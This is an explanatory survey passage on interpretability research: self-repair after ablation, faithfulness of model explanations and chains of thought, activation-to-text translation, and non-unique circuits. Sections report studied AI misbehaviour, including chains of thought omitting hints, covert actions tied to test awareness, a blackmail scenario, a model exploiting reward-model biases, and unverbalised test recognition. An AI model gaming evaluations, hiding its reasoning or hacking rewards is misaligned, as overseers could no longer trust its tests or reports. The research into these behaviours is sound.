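In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) found that larger models repaired themselves less well than smaller ones, despite having more parts. They tested six Pythia models, all trained on the same text in the same order. They used the same kind of sentence about two names and removed heads that contributed 0.5 to the margin. In the smallest model, with 410 million parameters, the other parts restored about 0.55, so the margin ended slightly higher than it began. In the largest, with 12 billion, about 0.38 of the loss remained.

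Much of the difference came from copy-suppression heads, which lower the score of the name that the model is about to give. When the main heads are missing, the copy-suppression heads have less to suppress, so they subtract less from the margin. This can offset more of the lost margin in the smallest model, where they normally subtract about 1.1, than in the largest, where they subtract only 0.2.

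The researchers also removed heads worth about 0.8, then repeated the test while holding the copy-suppression heads and selected backup heads at their normal outputs. The table shows four of the six models. A negative fall means the margin rose.

| Parameters | Direct loss | Fall in margin | Fall with responses blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | 0.82 |
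| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

The larger models still have active backups, but they recover less of the loss. They may also be harder to trace, because one head supplied at least 90 per cent of the helpful response from backup heads in the 1-billion-parameter model, while the 12-billion-parameter model needed 34 heads to reach that share. The sentences all follow a few templates, so other skills may show a different pattern.

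Self-repair can also hide damage from people who test only behaviour. Developers often compress a model by storing its weights less precisely. When Gupta and colleagues did this crudely to ten heads in the smallest model, the heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 but the margin fell by only 0.54.

### Backups or counterweights

Some apparent repair may not involve a backup. Suppose one part of a network adds 10 to a score and another subtracts 30 per cent of whatever the first part adds, so the score is 7. Without the first part, the second has nothing to subtract, and the score falls by 7 instead of 10. A researcher would report that the network had repaired 30 per cent of the loss, although nothing had taken over the missing part's job.

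Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair generally works this way. They tested the idea by weakening a signal gradually instead of deleting it. An emergency backup should do nothing until the signal is weak enough, while a counterweight should respond in proportion to the weakening from the start.

They asked four language models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the answer. The researchers moved these neurons in steps from their normal activation towards the one they have for the opposite kind of statement, and measured how the contributions of later parts changed. They fitted each part with a straight line,

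contribution = a + γλ,

where λ is the strength of the signal (1 when normal, 0 when neutral and −1 when reversed), a is the part's contribution when the signal is neutral, and γ is how strongly the part responds to the signal. Of 81 later parts, 68 responded reliably. For 52 of these γ was negative, which makes them counterweights, and the other 16 reinforced the signal. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the contributions at intermediate strengths fairly well.

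This is good evidence against an emergency switch in these models, but a straight line doesn't rule out backups. If a is 2 and γ is −2, a part contributes nothing when the signal is normal and 2 when it is neutral. Its contribution changes linearly with the signal, but Gong and colleagues would also count it as a backup, because it is idle in the intact model and helps when the main part fails. So the two accounts are more compatible than they first appear.

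The counterweight account does fit the late MLP layers in Chinchilla and the copy-suppression heads in Pythia. There is also evidence that parts oppose one another in normal use. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) finds that layers in five of seven model families tend to undo part of what the previous layer added. But GPT-2 is one of the two exceptions, so this pattern can't explain its self-repair.

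If Ahmad and colleagues are right, compensation may be easier to interpret than it seemed. They found that the parts that responded most strongly tended to have the weights most closely aligned with the main neurons' output. Researchers could use this to look for likely counterweights before removing anything. But most of the evidence comes from one true-or-false task and from parts chosen for their recognisable effect on words about truth.

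### Degeneracy in living circuits

Biologists distinguish duplication from degeneracy. Duplicate parts have the same structure, such as two identical smoke sensors. Degenerate parts have different structures and can do the same job in some conditions but not in others. A smoke sensor and a heat sensor are degenerate. Both detect a blaze, but only the smoke sensor detects a smouldering cushion, and only the heat sensor detects a hot flame that gives off no smoke.

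Someone who understands one duplicate part understands the other, but degenerate parts need separate explanations. Degenerate parts are easier to discover from outside, though, because some inputs affect them differently. The engineer could find both fire sensors by testing the alarm with a smouldering cushion and then with a smokeless flame.

A classic biological example is the circuit that controls the pyloric rhythm, a fast rhythm in the stomachs of crabs and related animals. *Two central pattern generators from the crab, Cancer borealis, respond robustly and differentially to extreme extracellular pH* explains that a group of three pacemaker neurons drives the rhythm and periodically inhibits two other types of neuron, which therefore fire at different times. In 2004, Prinz, Bucher and Marder reported that computer models of this circuit with very different settings could produce nearly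 the same rhythm.

*When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* describes collections of simulated circuits. In one collection, the neurons always start and stop firing in the same order, even though seven of the 15 parameters vary across more than 94 per cent of their allowed range.

Such variety makes averages misleading. Suppose a rhythm requires only that the strengths of two connections multiply to 12. Strengths of 2 and 6 work, and so do 6 and 2, but averaging the two circuits gives 4 and 4, which multiply to 16. A researcher who averaged measurements from many animals could therefore describe a circuit that wouldn't work. This problem arises when comparing different circuits, whereas self-repair happens within a single network.

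A single brain can also change while its behaviour stays the same, which neuroscientists call representational drift. *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* describes an influential study by Driscoll and colleagues, in which mice had already learned to run a maze almost perfectly. Neurons in the posterior parietal cortex gradually changed which locations they responded to, so a decoder trained on one day's activity did worse on days further from that one.

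*Stable task information from an unstable neural population* suggests that redundancy could keep behaviour stable while individual neurons change. If later brain areas use only the sum of two neurons' firing rates, behaviour stays the same when those rates shift from 7 and 3 to 4 and 6 over some weeks. A researcher who had learned to interpret only the first neuron would be misled by the shift, but one who recorded both could find the sum.

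Drift is weaker in some brain regions than in others. *A persistent prefrontal reference frame across time and task rules* found only small changes in the mouse prefrontal cortex, which seemed to depend on time rather than practice. Models trained on one day's recordings predicted a mouse's position a week later equally well whether the mouse had practised daily or taken a break.

An AI network doesn't drift in this way while its weights are fixed, but further training can reorganise it without changing its performance, as happened when the circuit in one of the recurrent networks shrank. An explanation of a network may therefore need checking after each update, even if the results of every behavioural test stay the same.

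### Redundancy that is easy to read

Stable behaviour doesn't have to come from obscure causes. Engineers build redundancy into error-correcting codes, which protect messages from noise, and these codes are easy to understand. One of the simplest sends four message bits, d₁ to d₄, followed by three check bits:

c₁ = d₁ + d₂ + d₄

c₂ = d₁ + d₃ + d₄

c₃ = d₂ + d₃ + d₄

Each check bit is 0 if its sum is even and 1 if odd. For the message 1011, the check bits are 0, 1 and 0. If noise flips the third message bit, the receiver gets 1001 with the same check bits. The first sum still matches its check bit, but the second and third don't. d₃ is the only message bit in the second and third sums but not the first, so the receiver flips it back.

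The receiver can correct a mistake in any one of the seven bits. Someone who flipped one bit at a time and looked only at the corrected message would conclude that none of the bits mattered, as the engineer did with the fire sensors. Yet three short equations explain the arrangement, and the receiver can use the failed checks to identify the wrong bit.

An error-correcting code is readable because its designers know which bits protect which, every bit has a single role, and the same rule applies to every message. Researchers studying a language model don't start with that knowledge. An attention head that acts as a backup may have other roles, and the amount of repair can change from one token to the next. The model's output also doesn't show whether any repair has taken place.

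These obstacles arise when researchers do not know how the redundancy is arranged. They can sometimes find out, as Gong and colleagues did for one circuit. Training can also reduce the problem. Gao and colleagues trained sparse transformers that could not easily make up for a missing circuit.

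## Whether a system's own account reveals its reasoning

Removing parts of a network to study it is slow, and backup components can hide the effect. Asking a language model how it reached its answer seems quicker. If the model gives the same sensible explanation every time, and the explanation fits its behaviour, that may seem to be all the interpretation needed.

Whether a system's explanation reveals its reasoning depends on which standard the explanation meets. Suppose a hotel uses a language model to sort complaints, and the model marks one as urgent "because the guest may have smelled a gas leak". The explanation is plausible if a sensible person might give that reason. It is consistent with the model's behaviour if the model marks complaints about gas leaks as urgent, but doesn't when someone deletes the mention of gas. It is true of the mechanism only if the model represented the danger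 of a leak and used that representation to mark the complaint as urgent.

A model that reacted only to the word "gas" could give the same explanation and pass the same checks. Its reliance on the word would show only when a guest complained that the nearest gas station was closed. Researchers call an explanation faithful when it accurately describes the process that produced the answer. Plausibility is weak evidence of faithfulness in language models, because they learn from a vast amount of text in which people give plausible reasons for things.

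### A sum and its explanation

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces the internal steps of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. To add 36 and 59, the example discussed earlier, the model uses two parallel paths, one for the rough size of the total and one for its final digit. But when asked how it got 95, it describes the method children learn at school.

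| Part of the answer | The model's explanation | The steps traced inside it |
|---|---|---|
| Final digit | 6 + 9 = 15, so write 5 | Numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a total ending in 5 |
| Size of the total | Carry the 1, then 1 + 3 + 5 = 9 | The total is somewhere near 92 |
| Answer | Put the 9 before the 5 | Find the number near 92 that ends in 5 |

The model's explanation is partly right, since the steps for the final digit are much the same in both columns. But the explanation includes carrying a 1, while the traced steps include an estimate of the total instead.

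Its answers would not reveal the discrepancy, because the school method and the parallel paths both give 95 and agree on every other sum that the model gets right. Even a mistake might not reveal it. If the model answered 85, it could have forgotten to carry the 1, or its estimate could have been slightly low, so that it looked for a number ending in 5 between 85 and 94. The model's explanation is plausible and fits its behaviour, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to know how the model adds.

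Training helps explain why the model adds one way and describes another. It learned to explain addition from text in which people describe the school method, but it learned to add by predicting the answers to sums, and nothing in that training required the two skills to be connected. The model also writes its explanation after the answer, in a new computation that doesn't necessarily report the earlier one.

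The explanation is still useful because it shows that 95 is correct, and a reader can check each line. A justification can be good without describing how anyone found the answer, as when a mathematician guesses a result and proves it later. The traced steps are themselves a reconstruction, because the tracing method replaces some of the model's components with more readable substitutes that imitate the originals imperfectly.

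### Reasoning written before the answer

Many models now write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text is more likely to be faithful than an explanation written afterwards, because the model uses its earlier words as input when it produces later ones. If it writes out the multiplication of two long numbers, for example, its answer may depend on the intermediate results.

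In 2025, Yanda Chen and others at Anthropic tested how much such text leaves out. They gave models each multiple-choice question twice, once without a hint and once with a hint that pointed to a particular answer. The hint might be a remark that a Stanford professor favours option C, or an answer key left in the data accompanying the question. When the hint made a model switch to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its chain of thought mentioned using the hint.

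The percentages count only the answers that a hint changed. If a hint changed 200 answers out of 1,000 and the model mentioned relying on it in 50 of those 200, the score would be 25 per cent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 25 per cent and DeepSeek R1 averaged 39 per cent. The researchers corrected for answers that would have changed by chance. Scores were lower on the harder of the two question sets. Chains of thought that failed to mention the hint were usually longer than those that did, so brevity didn't explain the omission.

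This is strong evidence that a chain of thought can omit a cause of the answer, but weaker evidence that the text is useless. A model can pick option C because of a hint without writing anything down, so the experiment studies cases where the model didn't need to write out its reasoning. It may have much less choice about doing so when a task requires twenty dependent steps.

There is also evidence that written reasoning affects what models do. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. The models in this work often wrote that they suspected a test. They took covert actions more often when the researchers removed those remarks from the reasoning, and less often when the researchers added such remarks. The written reasoning therefore influenced the models' actions, even if it was not a full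 record of what produced them.

Text that plays a part in the reasoning may still be hard to understand. The Decoder reports that words such as "marinade" and "overshadow" appeared far too often in these chains of thought, with several meanings that the researchers found difficult to determine.

### Turning activations into sentences

Someone who doesn't trust what a model writes could try to translate its activations instead. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this without first specifying what any activation means. An autoencoder compresses its input into another form, in this case ordinary language, and then tries to recover the original.

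The method uses two extra networks, both of which begin as copies of the model under study. Training repeats the following steps:

1. Run the model on some text and record the activation at one token, from a layer in the middle or later part of the network.
2. Insert the activation into a fixed prompt, in the place where one word would go, and give the prompt to the verbaliser. The verbaliser writes a description in four or five short passages.
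3. Give the description, and nothing else, to the reconstructor. This copy keeps only the layers up to the one that supplied the activation, and it turns the text back into a list of numbers.
4. Measure the squared distance between the reconstructed activation and the original.
5. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce that distance, and reward the verbaliser for descriptions that led to a small one.

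The score for the finished pair is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation).

A reconstructor that ignored the description and always returned the mean activation would have a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0, and a perfect one would have an FVE of 1. For example, if an activation is (0.6, 0.8) and the mean is (0.2, 0.4), the squared distance between them is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. If the reconstructor returns (0.8, 0.6) from the description, the squared error is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. If every activation gave these figures, the FVE would be 1 − 0.08/0.32 = 0.75. The pairs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained for Claude models reached FVEs between 0.6 and 0.8.

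The score does not reward writing in English, let alone English that people can understand. To get readable English, the researchers first trained both networks on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they asked to read snippets of text and describe what a language model would be thinking about at the point where each snippet stopped. The verbaliser learned to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce activations from the summaries. This raised the FVE to about 0.3 or 0.4 before the main training began. A penalty also limited how far the verbaliser drifted from its starting style.

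The summaries used in the preparation are one model's guesses about another model's processing, and the researchers acknowledge that they bring in unknown biases. But in tests where the researchers knew roughly what an activation should contain, such as a user's occupation, the descriptions became more informative as later training improved reconstruction. Some of the gains were small, such as a rise in accuracy from 83 to 86 per cent on one classification test.

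#### Checking a description by changing it

To test whether the model uses what a description mentions, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited descriptions and converted the edits into interventions. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 had to finish a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the line break before the second line, the description already mentioned "rabbit".

The researchers replaced the description's references to rabbits with references to mice and changed the habits and the carrots to match. They passed both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other to get a direction in activation space. When they pushed the model's activation far enough in this direction, it stopped ending the poem with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house". The intervention worked only about half the time, and some of the poems became incoherent. The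 result still supports the claim that the model planned its rhyme in advance, because editing a description unrelated to the plan should not have changed the plan in this specific way.

A second case is closer to the sum that Haiku explained wrongly. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and told it to use a calculator that they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 itself before using the calculator. A separate method for tracing influence supported this and showed that the model relied more on its own earlier answer than on the calculator's. A user who saw only the reply would have assumed that 491 came from the calculator.

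### Awareness of being tested

These translations matter most for things that a model represents but doesn't write, such as whether it is being tested. If a model behaves well partly because it has recognised a test, its consistency across tests is weak evidence of how it will act elsewhere.

In one of Anthropic's tests, a model learns that an engineer called Kyle plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him. In the transcript that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined, it never wrote that the situation might be a test, but its activations, translated into text, described a scenario that felt constructed to manipulate it.

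To look for this more widely, they took 16 evaluations from Anthropic's own testing, seven of the model's alignment and nine of its abilities. They picked 50 tokens at random from each response, translated the activations at those tokens into descriptions, and asked another model whether any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with that model 97 per cent of the time.

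The translations indicated awareness of being tested in more than 5 per cent of responses on 10 of the 16 evaluations. On seven of those 10, the model never mentioned a test in writing. Written awareness passed 5 per cent only on the blackmail evaluation. For comparison, the researchers examined 50 transcripts of real programming work inside Anthropic. The method flagged two, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations. Noqta, a technology site, puts the rate at about 16 per cent on tests of destructive coding and 26 per cent on a programming benchmark, against less than 1 per cent in ordinary conversations that users had agreed to share.

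Nobody can look up what the model really represented and mark the translations right or wrong. The researchers instead changed things that ought to affect awareness and checked whether the measure followed:

- They pushed the model's activations towards or away from a direction associated with being tested. On all six evaluations they tried, the measure rose and fell accordingly.
- They rewrote the questions from 11 evaluations to resemble real requests, so that a chemistry problem became a message from someone who had just made a compound. The measure fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

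Together with the gap between tests and real use, this is good evidence that the translations pick up something related to test awareness. It doesn't make the percentages meaningful on their own, because they depend on how many tokens the researchers sample. If 2 per cent of the descriptions in a response mentioned a test, a sample of 50 would catch at least one with probability

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 0.64,

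while a sample of 100 would do so with probability 0.87. Sampling can also miss awareness altogether. On the blackmail evaluation, the translations found less of it than the model's own writing did, apparently because the relevant remarks took up a small part of a long response.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5, which sets out its safety testing, reports that the model recognised tests and reasoned about grading at significant rates, and did not always put this into words. In November 2026, Anthropic announced two versions of a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), both versions said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic accepts that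 this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict, and says it also relies on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, outside testers and interpretability research.

More frequent remarks about tests could mean the model is more suspicious, or only that it is more forthcoming about suspicions that earlier models also had. Counting the remarks can't show which is true. Comparing them with translated activations could help, if the translations were about equally sensitive for each model.

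### Finding a hidden motive

The researchers also tried the method on a version of the hidden-objective audit described earlier. The target was a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku that exploited supposed biases in the system that scored its answers, such as higher scores for recipes that included chocolate. An AI investigator had to discover the odd behaviour and also show that the model recognised the biases as known flaws in the scoring.

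Investigators who couldn't see the training data succeeded in 12 per cent of runs when they used the translations, according to The Decoder. Investigators who relied on conversation or sparse autoencoders almost never succeeded. Noqta reports success rates of 12 to 15 per cent with the translations and under 3 per cent with the alternatives.

An investigator who fails seven times in eight is unreliable, but the successes are informative. The target model had learned about the biases from invented documents about an Oxford study, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues left those documents out of the verbaliser's training text. The verbaliser could still sometimes name the study because it started as a copy of the target, so its weights already held what the target had learned.

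The choice of layer made a large difference. Translations from just before the middle of the network mentioned the flaws in the scoring, while those from two-thirds of the way through mentioned particular habits but not the idea that connected them. A translation that contains no sign of a motive is therefore poor evidence that the model has none. The method mainly helped investigators explain the habits they had already found, and did little to help them find more.

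### Why a good reconstruction can come from a false description

The verbaliser and the reconstructor are trained together, so they could develop a private code. Suppose there are only two activations to describe, one for text about cooking and one for text about tax. If the verbaliser writes "a castle at dawn" for cooking and "a castle at dusk" for tax, the reconstructor can learn to recover both activations perfectly. The FVE would be 1 even though both descriptions were false.

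Something like this happened in early experiments, when some runs without the preliminary training on summaries produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved. In the finished systems, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. If the information had been hidden in the exact wording, reconstruction should have collapsed, but it became only slightly worse. That largely rules out such a code, though the researchers expect that enough further training would produce one.

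False statements are a more practical problem. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser wrongly described it as referring to a particular chronicle. The Decoder reports that claims about general themes were right about 64 per cent of the time, and specific claims such as quotations or numbers only 24 per cent. The rate of false claims stayed roughly level during training, while reconstruction kept improving.

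A false detail could survive because it still helps the reconstructor. If the activation mainly encodes "Korean court history", the name of a famous Korean chronicle will lead the reconstructor close to the right activation, whether or not the name appeared in the text. The researchers found that deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to settle whether any single claim was true. Repetition was a better guide, because claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

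Those checks all concern the text the model was reading, which a person can consult. A claim such as "the model suspects a trick" can't be checked that way, so the figure of 64 per cent can't be carried over to claims about the model's reasoning, which could be more or less reliable. The verbaliser is also a capable language model, so it might infer from an activation about an engineer's affair that the scene is probably a test, even if the target model never did.

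Linear probes and sparse autoencoders are less open to this objection because they apply simpler operations to the activation, which makes them less able to add details that aren't there. They are also less expressive, since a researcher has to choose in advance what a probe should detect, or work out afterwards what a sparse feature stands for. The translations are best used as the researchers themselves recommend, as a source of hypotheses to test with other methods. For instance, when Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions kept referring to a Russian speaker long before the reply began. This led the team to suspect, and then find, faulty training examples that paired a translated question with an untranslated answer.

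Even a perfectly accurate translation would describe only what one activation contains at one point in the text, which leaves out most of what an account of a mechanism needs. The researchers say it can't show how representations combine from layer to layer or which algorithm the model is running. For the sum 36 + 59, the translations might read "the total is near 92" at one layer and "the answer is 95" at another, but they would not show that the model combined the estimate with the final digit to produce the answer.

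### Reasoning without text

The couplet and the rigged tool both show a model working something out before it writes anything. All language models do this to some extent. Each layer can build on the work of the one before, so the number of layers limits how many successive steps a model can take in a single pass. To take more, an ordinary model has to write a token and read it back, so a long calculation tends to produce text along the way.

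A model can be designed to reason without writing out its intermediate steps. In Coconut, a method that Shibo Hao and colleagues described in 2024, the model feeds the activation from its last layer back in as its next input, without turning it into a word. It can repeat this several times before it resumes writing. These intermediate steps are lists of numbers, so that part of the reasoning leaves no chain of thought to read.

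Developers are attracted to having models reason in activations instead of words because activations can carry more information. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 131,072 can carry at most 17 bits, because 2¹⁷ = 131,072. An activation made of 4,096 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, has room for 65,536 bits. A model won't use nearly all of that space, but it could keep several unfinished possibilities open where writing a sentence would force it to choose one.

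Losing the chain of thought would also hurt an interpreter. It may be incomplete, but anyone can read it, search it and compare it with what the model does next. Translating activations instead takes a lot of computation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generate about 500 tokens of description for each activation, so covering a response of 10,000 tokens would take about 5 million, and they consider anything much longer impractical. Translation may also miss some content. For example, they mention that a model with a hidden trigger might be unable to put the trigger into words, even though other internal methods could detect it.

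Developers have begun to treat this as a question to settle before training. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses Claude Mythos Preview, has a section on opaque reasoning among the capabilities that bear on the model's risk. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that before the company builds significant algorithmic advances into training, it now assesses how far they would affect safety and monitorability (how well people can oversee what a model is doing). The timing matters because telling a model trained to reason in activations to write everything down wouldn't be enough. The model would produce readable text, but someone would still have to find out whether the text described the reasoning or only justified the answer, as the school method for 36 + 59 did.

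## Whether a network's mechanism has one correct description

A researcher who can read a network's weights, record every activation, and change any part to observe the effect might still find several incompatible explanations that pass every test researchers apply. The weights determine exactly what arithmetic the network does, but they don't determine how to summarise it, and people can only use an explanation that is a summary.

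Statisticians call a model identifiable if data can determine a single value for each of its parameters. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, apply the idea to explanations of networks. A method of explanation is identifiable if exactly one explanation meets its standard of validity. They tested this on networks small enough for a computer to check almost every possible explanation.

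### Exclusive-or

Exclusive-or takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. More than one combination of simpler logic gates can compute it. One combination checks that at least one input is 1 but not both. Another checks whether only the first is 1 or only the second is 1.

| Inputs | At least one on | Both on | Only the first on | Only the second on | Exclusive-or |
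|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column equals "at least one on" minus "both on", and it also equals the sum of the two "only" columns. Imagine a network that has a hidden unit for each of the four middle columns, adds the results of both calculations, and answers 1 if the total is above 0.5. Every answer is still right if a researcher deletes the two "only" units, or deletes the other two instead.

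Each pair of units is therefore a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour perfectly. The network uses both recipes at once, so a fuller description would include both. But a researcher who asks only whether a circuit works on its own could accept either pair as the whole explanation.

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute exclusive-or. They tested every possible circuit by deleting the rest of the network, and 85 circuits had perfect accuracy. They then looked for ways to interpret each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

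### Several readings of one unit

A unit can be interpreted in several ways because its activation usually takes more than two values, and the interpreter has to decide which of them count as "on". Suppose two units compute h₁ = 2a + b and h₂ = a + 2b from the inputs a and b, and the network outputs |h₁ − h₂|.

| a, b | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
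| 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

If h₁ counts as "on" above 0, it shows whether at least one input is on. If the cut-off is 1, it shows whether a is on, and if the cut-off is 2, whether both are on. The same cut-offs give h₂ three readings, with b in place of a. Of the nine combinations, three contain enough information to produce the right output:

- h₁ shows whether a is on, and h₂ shows whether b is on.
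- h₁ shows whether at least one is on, and h₂ shows whether both are.
- h₁ shows whether both are on, and h₂ shows whether at least one is.

All three readings are consistent with what the network does on ordinary inputs, but interchange interventions rule them all out. With (1, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, swapping h₁ gives an output of |2 − 3| = 1, but the first two readings predict 0. The third predicts 0 when (0, 0) is the base, but the output is 2. So there are many interpretations partly because consistency on ordinary inputs is a lenient standard.

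A stricter standard didn't produce a unique answer, however. Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, choosing an algorithm first and then searching for parts of the network that matched it under every interchange intervention. They tried only two of the 56 candidate algorithms for exclusive-or and found 159 perfect matches, with some for each of the two.

### More units and more tasks

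Larger networks had far more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues increased each hidden layer from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of algorithm matches rose from 8 to 3,700. The medians exclude networks for which the search found no explanation. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one algorithm match.

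The number of explanations fell when a network had to learn several logic gates at once, though the fall was no longer statistically significant beyond four gates. This is probably because learning more gates leaves a network with less spare capacity. Language models learn far more tasks than these networks but also have far more units, so these results don't show whether explanations of language models should be more ambiguous or less.

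Ambiguity persisted in a larger network, which had 784 inputs and learned to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits, each of which could be combined with any valid circuit through the earlier layers.

### Circuits in language models

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2. The model has about 32,500 edges, which are connections that carry one component's output to another. The team's method searches for a small set of edges that can do a task without any contribution from the others, then searches again with a penalty for reusing the same edges.

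For sentences like the one about Anna and Tom, two searches found circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Each circuit got every answer right, but they shared only 96 edges. Two random sets of those sizes would share about 46. Results were similar on eight other standard tasks, where pairs of accurate circuits shared 5 to 11 per cent of their combined edges.

Chen and colleagues' explanation is that a language model adds up many small contributions to reach its answer. Different sets of contributions can have nearly the same total, and the answer doesn't change as long as the right name still scores highest. There are about 30 million ways to choose ten contributions from thirty, so many of the totals are bound to be close.

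The researchers conclude that the model has no single essential circuit for the task, but some of their results suggest a common core. Across 20 searches, 7,382 edges appeared in at least one circuit, but only 11 appeared in every circuit. Those 11 edges alone gave over 90 per cent accuracy, and three of them gave 86.7 per cent. Removing those three edges from the circuits already found cut average accuracy to 52.3 per cent, little better than guessing between the two names. When the researchers banned the three edges from a new search, they found no circuit with more than 80 per cent accuracy.

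Chen and colleagues reply that no single one of the three edges is necessary, because the intact model stays at least 99.8 per cent accurate when any one of them is removed. They could also find accurate circuits without all three by treating "Anna and Tom" and "Tom and Anna" as separate tasks. This shows that the core depends on how researchers define the task, but not that the task as a whole lacks a core. Removing one of the original two circuits leaves 1,193 of the other's 1,289 edges in place, but accuracy falls to about 46 per cent, so the two are less independent than their small overlap suggests.

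### Whether the circuits are interchangeable

Two circuits can use different edges and still carry out the same computation. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this with a copying task. The model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and has to write D. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models.

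Circuits for rare tokens were larger than those for common tokens and had different edges. But edges found for only one frequency range also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most ranges recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. In interchange interventions, activations from one range could also replace those from another.

The tests might have been unable to detect real differences, so the researchers checked them on small transformers trained to follow two rules, copying from the prompt and recalling a memorised pair. The tests correctly detected different circuits for the two rules. This makes the main result convincing for copying, though a harder task might have several distinct solutions.

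Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, reaches a less reassuring conclusion about the sentences with two names. He tested whether two competent analysts would give a regulator the same account of GPT-2 small. He varied seven choices analysts must make, such as how to disable an edge and how to score a circuit, using only options from published work. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement about which layers matter most and how many components it has.

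Two randomly chosen analyses produced different statements 73.2 per cent of the time. The most common statement, from 41.1 per cent of analyses, was that the behaviour depends mainly on many components in the early layers. The next most common, at 28.5 per cent, was that it depends on a few components in the late layers. Much of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and asked only which layers mattered most, the rate of disagreement fell to 27.1 per cent.

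Mahale argues that these circuits are not interchangeable because they succeed on different sentences. On average, two circuits agreed about 60 per cent of the time, almost exactly as often as their accuracy would predict if their mistakes were unrelated. This is a weak rebuttal of Makou and colleagues. About a third of the circuits had only ten edges, and the least accurate sizes were right only about half the time. For accurate circuits, the measure mostly compares rare mistakes. Two circuits that are each right 95 per cent of the time, with unrelated mistakes, agree on

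0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5 per cent

of sentences. They would show no agreement beyond chance, even if the same mechanism produced all their correct answers.

His figures are still a good reason not to rely on a single analysis, because a claim that a behaviour "happens in the early layers" may depend as much on the analyst's settings as on the model.

### Alternatives when the model is confident

In Cammarata's essay on readable neurons, removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changes its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked how many neurons such a change needs. He gave three smaller models questions such as who killed the father of the film's main character. For each question, he chose 12 influential neurons and overwrote them with their activations from a simpler question, such as who the main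 character is. He then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12.

The full group of neurons changed the preferred answer in 28 cases. In 17 of these, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it. This was true of 13 of the 15 cases where the right answer's score led by less than 4, but only 4 of the 13 cases with a larger lead. Yavuz chose this cut-off after seeing some of the data, so the pattern needs confirmation.

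Simple arithmetic could produce the same pattern. Suppose each of the 12 neurons can reduce the lead by 1. If the lead is 3, any four neurons can reverse it, and the 12 divide into three such groups with no neurons in common. If the lead is 7, reversing it takes eight neurons, and any two groups of eight must share at least four. The separate alternatives disappear, although the neurons work the same way in both cases. Finding no separate alternatives when a model is confident is therefore poor evidence that its mechanism is unique.

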